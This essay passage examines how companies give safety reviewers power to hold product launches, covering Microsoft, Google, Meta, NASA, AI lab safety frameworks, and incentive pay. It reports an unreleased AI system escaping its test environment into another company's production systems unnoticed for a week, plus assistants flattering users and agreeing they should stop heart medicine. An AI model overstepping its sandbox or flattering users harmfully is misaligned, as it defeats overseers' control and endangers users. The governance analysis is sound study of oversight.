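A more recent case resembles the medication example. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the review of Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records and data from devices such as fitness trackers. The reviewers and the product team worried that users would leave out important facts. Someone asking about calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight, which would make a blood clot more likely. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions,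 and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, as did members of the public. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to a limited group of adults in the United States.

The team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence, and nearly 30% were products built for particular customers. In the same period, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products through a broader process. Staff answer a few factual questions, and software selects the requirements that apply.

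A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents sits above the reviewers, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and the people in charge of responsible AI also report to a committee of the board. Quarterly meetings are too infrequent for a launch three weeks away, so the reviewers' relationship with the product team probably matters more in most cases.

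The published submission counts show that teams use the process, but not how often it changed a product against a team's wishes. Microsoft chose the case studies, and all the products in them went ahead. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's statement that it has declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, so refusal is at least possible. The process also relies on product teams to recognise when their product meets a criterion. A team in a hurry might overlook this, and a researcher who knows the criteria can point it out.

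### Putting the concern in writing

At a company without such a process, a researcher can still make a concern harder to lose. The message about the medication problem might read:

> In 36 of 200 test conversations of more than forty messages, the assistant agreed with a user who wanted to stop taking a prescribed heart medicine. I attach the transcripts and instructions for repeating the test. I recommend launching only once a filter brings this rate below 2 in 200 on new conversations of the same kind. The press announcement goes out on 14 May, so we need a decision from the vice president for messaging by 12 May.

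A specific claim is more likely to keep its meaning when managers summarise it. A manager can leave out a figure such as "36 of 200", but can't easily change it to "some quality issues" without realising that the meaning has changed. Attaching the evidence lets a sceptical executive check the claim without relying on anyone's summary.

The proposed condition narrows the decision to whether to wait for one filter to pass one test. It also prevents the product team from later satisfying the objection with a different, easier fix.

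The deadline shows when a delay is about to become an approval. It works better if the researcher also says what they will do if they get no answer, such as raise the matter with the vice president's boss on 13 May. Naming the decider keeps everyone on the email from assuming that someone else will reply. It also requires a particular person to accept the risk, and most people read a document more carefully when it names them.

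None of this works against someone who is simply opposed. The engineer who worried about flood insurance had a specific claim and a workable fix, and the client still refused. If he had raised the concern in writing, the client or his manager might at least have had to put the refusal in writing too.

Managers can be wary of written warnings because the company might have to hand them over in a lawsuit. An executive may take a written warning more seriously for this reason, or may ask researchers to raise concerns only in person. A researcher is more likely to be heard if the message sticks to the test results and the proposed fix, and leaves out guesses about why the product team hasn't acted.

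## The right to hold a launch

A researcher who escalates a concern has to get an answer before the launch date, because the product launches if nobody answers. A hold stops the launch until someone answers, so the product team has to get the answer instead. If a reviewer had a hold on the assistant that agrees with people who want to stop their medicine, the assistant would not launch while the vice president for messaging ignored the email, even if that lasted until June.

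Firms use words like "approval" and "sign-off" for many different arrangements, some of which give reviewers no power to stop a launch. These arrangements differ mostly in details that people rarely think about until there is a dispute.

### The parts of a hold

Something has to trigger the review of a launch. The trigger may be a list of criteria, like Microsoft's three for sensitive uses, a numerical threshold, or any change to any product. A narrow trigger saves work but gives teams a reason to describe their product as something that doesn't need review. If only new AI products need review, the messaging team may describe its assistant as an update to the search box.

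The reviewer then applies a standard. A specific standard, such as "fewer than 2 bad conversations in 200", leaves little to argue about, but if the standard is only "safe enough", an executive can call the reviewer unreasonable. A standard also covers only what it mentions. OpenAI's safety tests could have blocked the flattering GPT-4o update, but none of them measured flattery.

Whether a launch goes ahead can depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the team adds a filter, runs 200 new conversations and finds no bad ones. The true rate of bad conversations could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the reviewer has to show that the assistant is dangerous, the reviewer now has no failures to cite and the launch goes ahead. If the team has to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

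A company also has to decide whether a product can launch if reviewers haven't replied by the deadline. Suppose they can examine 20 products a month and receive 30. If unreviewed products can launch, ten go out unexamined each month, and the company can weaken the review by not hiring more reviewers. If products have to wait, the queue grows by ten a month. After six months it holds 60 products and a new one waits three months, at which point executives probably start granting exceptions.

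No one whose bonus depends on a launch should be able to override a hold on it. If the vice president responsible for the product can overrule the reviewer, the hold is little more than a request. Recording who overrode a hold and why makes that person more personally responsible for the decision, and lets the company check later whether the reviewer or the executive was right.

If holds make a product team miss its quarterly goals, the team will fight every hold. The company could adjust the team's goals when a reviewer delays a launch, but then the team has less reason to find problems early. A sensible compromise would be to adjust the goals only if the team brought the product to review on time.

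### Why an executive can always take a hold back

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the claim that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. A company can give reviewers the decision on launches in its handbook, but it can later change that rule. Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and a reviewer has only the boss's promise not to interfere. The boss will keep that promise only while doing so is worth more to them than breaking it.

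In the model, a subordinate searches for projects they would like. Some of these would also benefit the boss, and others would harm the boss. If the boss judges each project, the subordinate knows that the boss will reject some good ones, and so searches less hard. The boss therefore promises to approve whatever the subordinate recommends.

The promise is easy to keep until a costly project turns up. The boss can then refuse it and avoid the loss, but the subordinate will never believe the promise again and will go back to searching less hard. Let V_D be the total value per period to both of them when the boss keeps the promise, and V_C the total when the boss decides everything. Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar now, and let L be the boss's loss from the costly project. The promise can survive if

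(V_D − V_C) / r > L

The left side is the present value of all future cooperation, and the right side is what the boss saves by breaking the promise once. The formula uses the two people's combined value because one can compensate the other through pay.

The model concerns projects that a subordinate wants to start, but the same reasoning applies to a launch that a reviewer wants to stop, with L as the cost of the delay. Cooperation includes researchers reporting problems early and product teams getting useful advice. If this cooperation is worth $5 million a year and the discount rate is 10%, it is worth $50 million today. An executive will honour a hold that costs $30 million and override one that costs $200 million. Everyone involved can work this out in advance, so the reviewer may never attempt the $200 million hold.

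Baker and colleagues show that the average outcome determines whether delegation is worth having, but the extreme outcomes determine whether it can last. Suppose two companies each have ten holds that cost $100 million in total. At the first, each hold costs $10 million, and the executive honours them all. At the second, nine holds cost $2 million each, and the tenth, on the flagship launch that outsiders care most about, costs $82 million. The executive honours the nine but breaks the promise on the tenth. A company can therefore truthfully report that it honours 90% of its holds while overruling its reviewers whenever a lot of money is at stake.

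The $50 million ceiling is also rather generous, because it applies only if the relationship goes on forever and one broken promise ends all cooperation. If there is a 15% chance each year that a reorganisation ends the arrangement, the ceiling falls to $20 million. If the researchers would cooperate again after two years, it falls to less than $9 million. Researchers who care about their work and would stay whatever happened are therefore in a weak position to defend a hold, unless somebody else would also punish the company for breaking it.

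L should be the net cost of the delay as the executive sees it. If the executive believes that a delay costing $200 million would save the company $160 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers, the net cost is $40 million and the executive leaves the hold in place. Evidence therefore matters even when a reviewer has the right to stop the launch.

Baker and colleagues also consider a boss who can't judge a proposal when it arrives and only learns later how it turned out. Here the subordinate is the one tempted to cheat. The boss lets the subordinate choose, expecting only proposals that benefit both, and takes that right away on discovering an abuse. This arrangement lasts only if a single abuse is worth less to the subordinate than keeping the right. Many launch holds fit this case, because an executive often can't tell whether a reviewer's objection is sound. A reviewer who holds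 a launch to win an argument about staffing might get the staff but lose the right to hold future launches.

The paper's last suggestion is for the firm to divest the unit. A separate company can own its decisions and protect them by contract, while a department has only the boss's promise to respect its decisions. Few technology companies would give a separate company control over their launches, but some have accepted outside limits or tried to imitate this independence internally.

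### Google's error budgets

Google's reliability engineers can hold launches without arguing for each hold, because their handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), ties holds to an error budget. The product manager sets a target for a service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. Launches are held when the budget is used up. If the service receives ten million requests in four weeks, 10,000 may fail, so a bad release that causes 4,000 failures uses 40% of the budget.

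A sample policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) stops releases when a service has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks, until the service is back within its reliability target. Urgent repairs and security fixes can still go out, and disputes go to the chief technology officer.

Engineers and the product manager agree on a budget for failures before they know which launch it will stop. Engineers can't demand perfect reliability, because the product manager has already decided that some failures are acceptable. A product team that wants to release more often can test more carefully and use less of its budget. A hold delays the team whose releases caused the failures, so that team has a reason to prevent them. This process is very different from a quarrel between a researcher and a product manager.

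An ethics team could try the same thing with an assistant, for example by allowing one dangerous answer in 10,000 medical conversations. But the team would need a reliable count of dangerous answers, and a bad answer about heart medication is much harder to recognise than a failed request. The rule also stops the next release only after the failures have happened. That is acceptable for an outage of a few minutes, but it can't stop a product's first launch or prevent a harm too serious to allow even once. A product manager who finds the target inconvenient can also ask for a looser one.

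### Meta's privacy review

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The resulting order, which took effect in April 2020, requires the company to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and to document its decisions.

The order addresses the problem that Baker and colleagues describe. Compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only an independent committee of the board, not the chief executive, can remove them. Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC that the company is complying, and a false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties. An outside assessor also checks the programme. Breaking the promise would therefore have far worse consequences for Meta than losing its reviewers' goodwill.

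The order covers only privacy. An assistant that handled its users' data perfectly could pass the review and still encourage them to stop taking their medicine. Because every modification triggers a review, the company has to review an enormous number of small changes, which gives it a strong reason to make each review quick.

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the earlier process, a product could not launch until human assessors had approved it. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision listing the risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that the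 company was also considering automating assessments in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Automating trivial reviews makes sense. A person who reads hundreds of forms about the colour of a button will probably miss the important one, and faster reviews give teams less reason to avoid the process. But the product team now describes its own product and confirms its own compliance. It is in the position of the informed subordinate in the economists' second model, whose right lasts only as long as staying honest is worth more than abusing that right once. A team is most likely to slant its answers on a launch that could greatly advance several careers, and software that relies only on the questionnaire can't detect this. Random human checks of finished questionnaires would help, especially if the checkers could stop a release.

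### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck the wing during the launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue their requests. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

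The shuttle programme was responsible for its schedule, its budget and granting exceptions to its own technical requirements. The investigators recommended an independent authority that would control the requirements, alone grant exceptions to them, and verify separately that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

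NASA tried one version of the right to hold a launch, then reorganised it. Its later rules give engineering, safety and medical specialists their own line of authority up to the head of the agency, separate from the line that runs the programmes. If a specialist and a programme manager disagree, the dispute goes up both lines. NASA prefers to settle it before anyone acts, but a manager may proceed at risk in the meantime after informing the next level up, so a specialist's objection does not always stop the work.

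The best test of the right to hold a launch was the flight of the space shuttle *Discovery* in July 2006. Before the launch, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally recorded that they were "no-go" because they worried that more foam would come off the fuel tank. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. *Discovery* returned safely.

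The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But everybody knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk, so Griffin couldn't have claimed afterwards that nobody warned him. Most technology companies could copy this part of NASA's system quickly, since recording an objection needs no separate budget or chain of command.

### Who decides under AI safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of the main AI developers are the closest thing most safety researchers have to a right to hold a launch. OpenAI's framework divides dangerous abilities into levels. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

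OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to deploy a model. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk is left and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

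At Anthropic, under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision after reading similar reports. Before a deployment goes ahead, they share the decision with the board and with a trust that appoints some of the directors. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, approve the response to a dangerous capability.

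| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | Staff who write and review the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate body named, but the board and the trust hear before deployment |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Staff who prepare the response plan | Internal governance bodies | No separate body named |

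None of these procedures lets a researcher stop a launch alone, though a bad test result may make it very awkward for the chief executive to go ahead. Anthropic also lets staff report anonymously that the company is breaking its policy, which may be more useful to a researcher who thinks the executives have misapplied a rule.

The frameworks also cover very few harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The researcher with the medication transcripts could not use the framework to hold the launch, even if the assistant was likely to kill somebody.

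A company can also change its framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, in February 2026 Anthropic walked back its pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. That may well be true, but Baker and colleagues' inequality would also predict the reversal, because competition had made the promise harder to keep. OpenAI's framework has long contained a milder clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

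### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that some users had seen results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The board approved it later.

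According to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the company's directors learned of the missed approval from an employee. The employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the approval.

The trial was small, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone, but the hold failed almost completely. The people running the trial either didn't think a limited trial needed approval or didn't wait for it. No technical barrier stopped them, and the board's later approval suggests that going ahead without it had no serious consequences. The arrangement had the advantage of involving two separate companies, which could have enforced a contract against each other. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, so a small trial was hardly worth a quarrel.

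### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI paused a training run and eventually gave its next model, Astra, a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, but these were separate events. Reports in August 2026 incorrectly gave the rating as the reason for the pause.

OpenAI's first pause in training followed an accident during an internal cybersecurity test, when an unreleased system broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had monitoring tools that could have caught the breach but had underestimated the system and not used them. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) attributes the pause to the incident.

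OpenAI's own announcements give this order of events:

- After the accident, OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its research systems.
- On the night of 6 August, it concluded from its own tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra. The next day it paused any work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements.
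- On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model.

The formal rating came after the large run had restarted. To its credit, OpenAI acted on a suspicion in early August. It had stopped some Astra work even though Astra was not involved in the accident. If it had waited for certainty, it would have continued training for another three and a half weeks.

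OpenAI gave the rating itself. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion only to "us" and "we", and neither its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) nor its *Path to Astra* (2026) names a person or committee. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group was supposed to judge whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and the chief executive or a designee was supposed to decide what to do, but the announcements don't confirm that this happened. The US government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay, since a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

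Altman told reporters that no single event had caused the slowdown. 杨 reports that Altman pointed to a series of research findings, including models that were misaligned to varying degrees, and Pachocki said that some of the new protections went beyond the framework. Executives therefore used their own judgement as well as the written rule. That rule is less strict than "Critical means stop" because it requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard.

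OpenAI acknowledges that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a costly delay, but much weaker evidence that researchers can impose one, because the company had just broken into somebody else's systems and had its own urgent reasons to slow down.

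One of OpenAI's new rules gives staff something close to a real hold. If the monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to reach an executive first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes alignment tests that a model has to pass before staff can use it internally. Both rules concern work inside the company, where a pause upsets colleagues but not customers or journalists.

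OpenAI later decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The phrase suggests that somebody judged a finished product against a standard.

### The case against holds

People who can stop a launch tend to stop too many. Economists such as Milton Friedman made this complaint about drug regulators. Newspapers report on the victims when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually don't know that it would have saved them.

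The same applies to a launch reviewer. Suppose that holding the assistant for a month would cost its users $10 million in lost benefits and remove a 2% chance of a $100 million harm. The hold prevents $2 million of expected harm, so on average it leaves people $8 million worse off. But a reviewer who approves the launch has a 2% chance of being blamed for the harm, while a reviewer who holds it risks nothing, because nobody complains to a journalist about getting an assistant a month late.

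This is a good argument against giving a reviewer the last word, but a weaker one against holds in general, because product managers have the opposite bias. They get the credit for an on-time launch and may have changed jobs before a slow harm appears. It is better to let someone who answers for both harmful launches and needless delays override a hold than to leave the decision to the reviewer or the product manager. The company could also require reviewers to estimate in writing what users lose from each delay, and judge them on those estimates as well as on the harms they miss.

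Avoidance is the more serious objection, because a reviewer who can hold a launch may learn less about it than one who can't. A product manager risks little by asking a researcher without that power for advice. If the researcher can stop the launch, the product manager may ask later, share less, or find a reason why the product doesn't need review. If review is required for tests on more than 1% of users, the team can run several tests on 0.9%, or split one large change into small ones that each look harmless. Google's launch engineers limited their checklist for this reason, even though they were only trying to keep services running.

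A broad trigger for review prevents some of this avoidance but creates the large volume of forms that Meta now wants software to read. Checking a random sample of launches that skipped review would take less work. If the company finds that a team should have asked for review, it could require full review of that team's next few launches, which would discourage teams that plan to launch again from skipping it.

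Short holds might also keep more goodwill than long ones. A reviewer could have the right to stop a launch for ten working days without anyone's permission, and the hold would then lapse unless a named executive renewed it. Ten days is long enough to build and test a filter for conversations about medication. The delay is also short enough for an executive to honour on most launches. After the hold lapses, the executive can no longer claim not to have known about the reviewer's concern.

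## Promotion, bonuses and performance ratings

How strongly a product team resists a delay depends partly on how much the delay would harm its members personally. At large technology firms, much of that harm comes through performance ratings, promotions and bonuses, and ethics and safety researchers don't decide any of these for the people who build the product.

### How a launch becomes a promotion

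Managers at large technology firms usually rate each employee at least once a year. Microsoft employees record their work in a tool called Connect and discuss it with their manager, generally two or three times a year, and the reviews affect bonuses, according to GeekWire. In early 2019, Facebook based bonuses on eligible earnings, an individual target, individual performance and company performance, according to Business Insider. For a promotion, the employee or their manager typically writes a case that the employee already works at the next level, and more senior staff compare it with other cases.

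Suppose the product manager of the medication assistant writes such a case. The manager can report that the assistant launched on schedule to 40 million people and that 6 million now use it every week. Senior staff who have never met the manager can check both numbers. The researcher who got a filter added can't count the people who kept taking their heart medicine because of it. The researcher's best evidence is the test, in which bad conversations fell from 36 in 200 to 1 in 200, and readers have to guess how many real users the filter protected.

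A short delay can also be expensive for employees if it pushes a launch into the next rating period. Suppose the period ends on 30 June and the launch slips from 20 June to 11 July. If a product manager's promotion then comes six months later, and is worth $40,000 a year, the manager loses $20,000, even though the three-week delay may hardly affect the company. It therefore helps a researcher who needs a delay to know when the rating period ends, because moving a launch from May to early June, within the same period, may cost the team much less.

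Some firms ask colleagues for written feedback before rating an employee. This gives researchers a little influence, since they can describe a product manager's decision to delay a launch as an achievement. Managers probably discount such praise, because colleagues who review each other have a reason to be kind.

### Shipping and safety as competing tasks

If a firm pays a bonus for work it can measure, employees may do less of the work it can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the example of teachers, who may teach the skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' scores. The economists then work out how large the bonus should be.

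Applied to a launch, the model has an employee who divides their effort between shipping and safety. The firm has an imperfect measure of the shipping work and none of the safety work. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured shipping. If the employee does some of both, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the firm of slightly more effort on shipping and on safety. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome one task becomes when the employee does more of the other. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of safety effort the employee gives up for each extra unit of shipping effort, so the numerator is the value of extra shipping minus the value of the safety work it displaces. In the denominator, r is the employee's dislike of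 risk and σ² is how much luck affects the shipping measure. An increase in either makes the best bonus smaller, because the firm has to compensate employees for the risk to their pay.

Suppose a product manager without a bonus spends 30 hours a week on shipping and 10 on safety, because they care about both. Every $10 of bonus for an hour's worth of shipping leads them to spend two more hours on shipping and one fewer on safety, so C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. An extra hour of shipping is worth $60 to the firm. If luck plays no part, the best bonus depends on the value of safety work as follows:

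| Value to the firm of an hour of safety work | Best bonus per hour of shipping | Hours on shipping | Hours on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | 42 | 4 |
| $40 | $40 | 38 | 6 |
| $120 | $0 | 30 | 10 |
| $160 | −$20 | 26 | 12 |

At $120, the firm should pay no shipping bonus, even though shipping is valuable and the firm can measure it perfectly. The last row would mean fining employees for shipping. They could avoid the fine by making their results look worse, so in practice the bonus there should also be zero.

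A firm that considers only shipping would pay $60 in every case. If an hour of safety work were worth $160, the firm would gain $720 of shipping a week (12 × $60) but lose $960 of safety (6 × $160), even before paying for the longer working week. However, B₂ counts only the firm's own gain from safety, so a firm that bears little of the harm its products do may be acting in its own interest when it pays a large shipping bonus.

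Holmstrom and Milgrom also study a more extreme version, in which an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. People like working up to a point, so on a fixed wage they will divide their time as the firm asks. Any bonus for the measured task then leads them to put all their effort into it. If the product is worthless without the neglected work, a fixed wage is best even for employees who don't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are disruptive and easy to measure. A builder in a hurry would neglect the details. Completion bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality. A reward for meeting a launch date works like a completion bonus, and the behaviour of an AI assistant in long conversations is at least as hard to specify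 as the quality of building work on a home.

One remedy in the paper is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weaker ones. Large technology firms do something similar when they separate product teams from researchers. But in the model, the second person can finish their tasks alone. A researcher can test the assistant alone but needs the product team's engineers to fix it, and the shipping bonus applies to those engineers.

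The economists also point out that a firm can restrict an employee's other activities instead of paying more for the one that is hard to measure. A required review partly does this, since the team must spend time on safety whatever its bonus depends on.

Some evidence from business fits the theory. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of very similar restaurants owned by the same chains typically got no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that incentive pay would lead these managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own. But the model is about pay over a short period, such as a quarter or a year. A firm could abolish its shipping bonuses and still promote people for launches, and a promotion may be worth much more to them than a bonus.

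### What product managers report

Researchers usually have to persuade product managers, but in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) found that product managers don't see themselves as the people who decide on ethics. The study, which first appeared in January 2025, combines 25 interviews with a survey of 303 people. The interviewees were product managers of various ranks in the United States, 80% of whom worked in the technology industry.

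Several interviewees described a conflict between responsible AI and their own rewards. One, whom the study calls Jae, said "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae also thought it would be a disaster for the company to stop people from shipping and not tell them how to proceed. Another, called Jack, said management had to tell employees it would measure them on responsibility, because otherwise everyone looks at growth and speed targets.

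In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as a challenge to using generative AI responsibly. More people named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like (77%), a lack of resources or tools (46%) and a lack of training (39%). Rewarding people for responsible work may therefore achieve little until they know what it involves. The survey also found that 27% said they faced no challenges. Because this and the 77% add up to more than 100%, either at least 12 people chose both answers or the table contains an error.

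About 80% of respondents had adopted at least one of eight responsible practices. The most common was protecting data privacy (47%), which a product manager can do alone. Only 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited a generative AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing or red teaming.

Smith and colleagues then examined how these practices related to conditions at the respondents' workplaces, allowing for industry and firm size. Leadership commitment, written principles and policies on generative AI were each associated with greater use of all eight practices. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of six, but their links to the other two, data privacy and transparency, were too weak to distinguish from chance. This fits the study's argument that people can take inexpensive steps on their own without a reward, while audits and adversarial testing need money, help from other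 teams and approval from above.

The sizes of these effects are easy to misread. The paper's summary describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio of 14.44. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people at firms without an AI policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which is a chance of 43%. People at firms with a policy would then be about 8.6 times as likely to do it.

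The difference between an odds ratio and a ratio of percentages is larger for common practices. The odds ratio linking written principles to responsible AI training is 7.06. If 30% of people working without written principles had taken the training, 75% of those working with them would have taken it, which is two and a half times the share. For leadership commitment, the odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42.

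Only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so the 14.44 is also a rough estimate. Respondents described their practices and their workplace at the same time, so the survey can't establish that one caused the other. A firm that takes AI risk seriously may both write a policy and pay for testing. People who run the tests are also more likely to know that a policy exists. All the answers are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how responsible they are.

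The sample is broader than the title suggests. Fewer than half of the survey respondents called themselves product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Many worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, and respondents could qualify just by using a chatbot for everyday work. Google funded the research, though this may not have influenced the findings. Most importantly for launches, the eight practices in the survey did not include delaying a release, although the paper lists it as an action that needs support from management.

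The product managers interviewed saw themselves more as guardrails, people who uphold rules set above them. Other studies, including Widder and colleagues' work on engineers, had portrayed them as gatekeepers who decide what goes ahead. One interviewee trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If engineers think the product manager decides and the product manager thinks an executive does, a product can launch with a problem that no one decided to accept.

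Product managers have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, since it makes them seem less responsible for what they ship, and they still control schedules and priorities. But if the description is even partly right, a researcher who has failed to convince a product manager might do better to ask for a rule from the executive who sets that manager's goals. The product manager can then enforce the rule without having to justify the tradeoff.

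### Facebook's 2019 bonus change

In February 2019 Facebook told its nearly 36,000 employees that their bonuses would partly depend on progress on social problems such as misinformation and hate speech. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that the old formula had six factors, including user growth, more sharing by users and better products. The company replaced them with four goals: making progress on the major social issues it faced, building new experiences that improve people's lives, supporting the businesses that rely on its services, and communicating better about itself.

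Facebook gave none of the goals a fixed weight and left the formula to a committee of its board. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said there was no easy formula for measuring progress and added, "This is going to be our first time figuring this out."

The change applied only to the company's part of the bonus, so it gave individual employees very little reason to behave differently. Suppose an engineer earns $150,000 and has a bonus target of 15%, which is multiplied by a company score and an individual score. If the board raises the company score from 100% to 110% for progress on misinformation, the engineer gets another $2,250, and so does every colleague on the same salary and target, including those who made the problem worse. The engineer has almost no influence over that score, which is shared with 36,000 people, but can do a lot to help a launch succeed. A successful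 launch that raises the engineer's individual score from 100% to 125% adds $5,625.

Changing the old bonus factors may have been more useful than adding the new goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a firm that can't measure safety can still encourage it by paying less for work that competes with it. Taking user growth out of everyone's bonus does that, though managers could still rate individuals on growth. Researchers could also cite the new goals when arguing with a product manager, because misinformation was now one of the company's four official priorities.

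There is little sign that the change affected launch decisions. About a year later, Anna Stepanov's team still had to ensure that its fixes to the News Feed did not significantly reduce engagement.

### Microsoft's security goals

In 2023 a Chinese group is thought to have broken into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior US officials. A government review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in April 2024. The next month, the company's *Security above all else* (2024) announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of other priorities, including new features.

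In August 2024 Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's review. Employees had to set a security goal and discuss their progress with their manager. GeekWire reports that the company didn't say how much this could affect anyone's pay.

Security counted for 10% of Nadella's cash bonus in the year to June 2025, according to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). The directors gave him a security score of 140% out of a possible 200%, which works out at about $1.05 million. Windows Central puts his total pay for the year at $96.5 million, so a score of zero would have reduced it by roughly 1%. His stock award, with a target value of $50 million, depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business, adjusted for returns to shareholders.

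The directors justified the 140% mostly by describing effort. They said Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, made progress in six areas of work and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. These points don't show whether its products had become harder to break into.

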